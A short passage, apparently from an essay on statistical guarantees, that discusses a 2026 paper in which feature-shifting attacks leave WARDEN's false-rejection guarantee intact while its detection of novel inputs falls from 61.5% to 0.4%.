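The certificate may also cover a different error from the one that matters to the user. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes WARDEN, a detector that updates itself as inputs arrive and has a guarantee on false rejections. In one test, an attacker moved the features of novel inputs towards those of the nearest known inputs. The guarantee held, and the average false-rejection rate fell from 5.8% to 4.5%. But the share of novel inputs that WARDEN detected fell from 61.5% to 21.6% when the attacker moved the features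 a quarter of the way, and to 0.4% at three quarters. The attacker could change the features directly, which is easier than finding an image that produces them.
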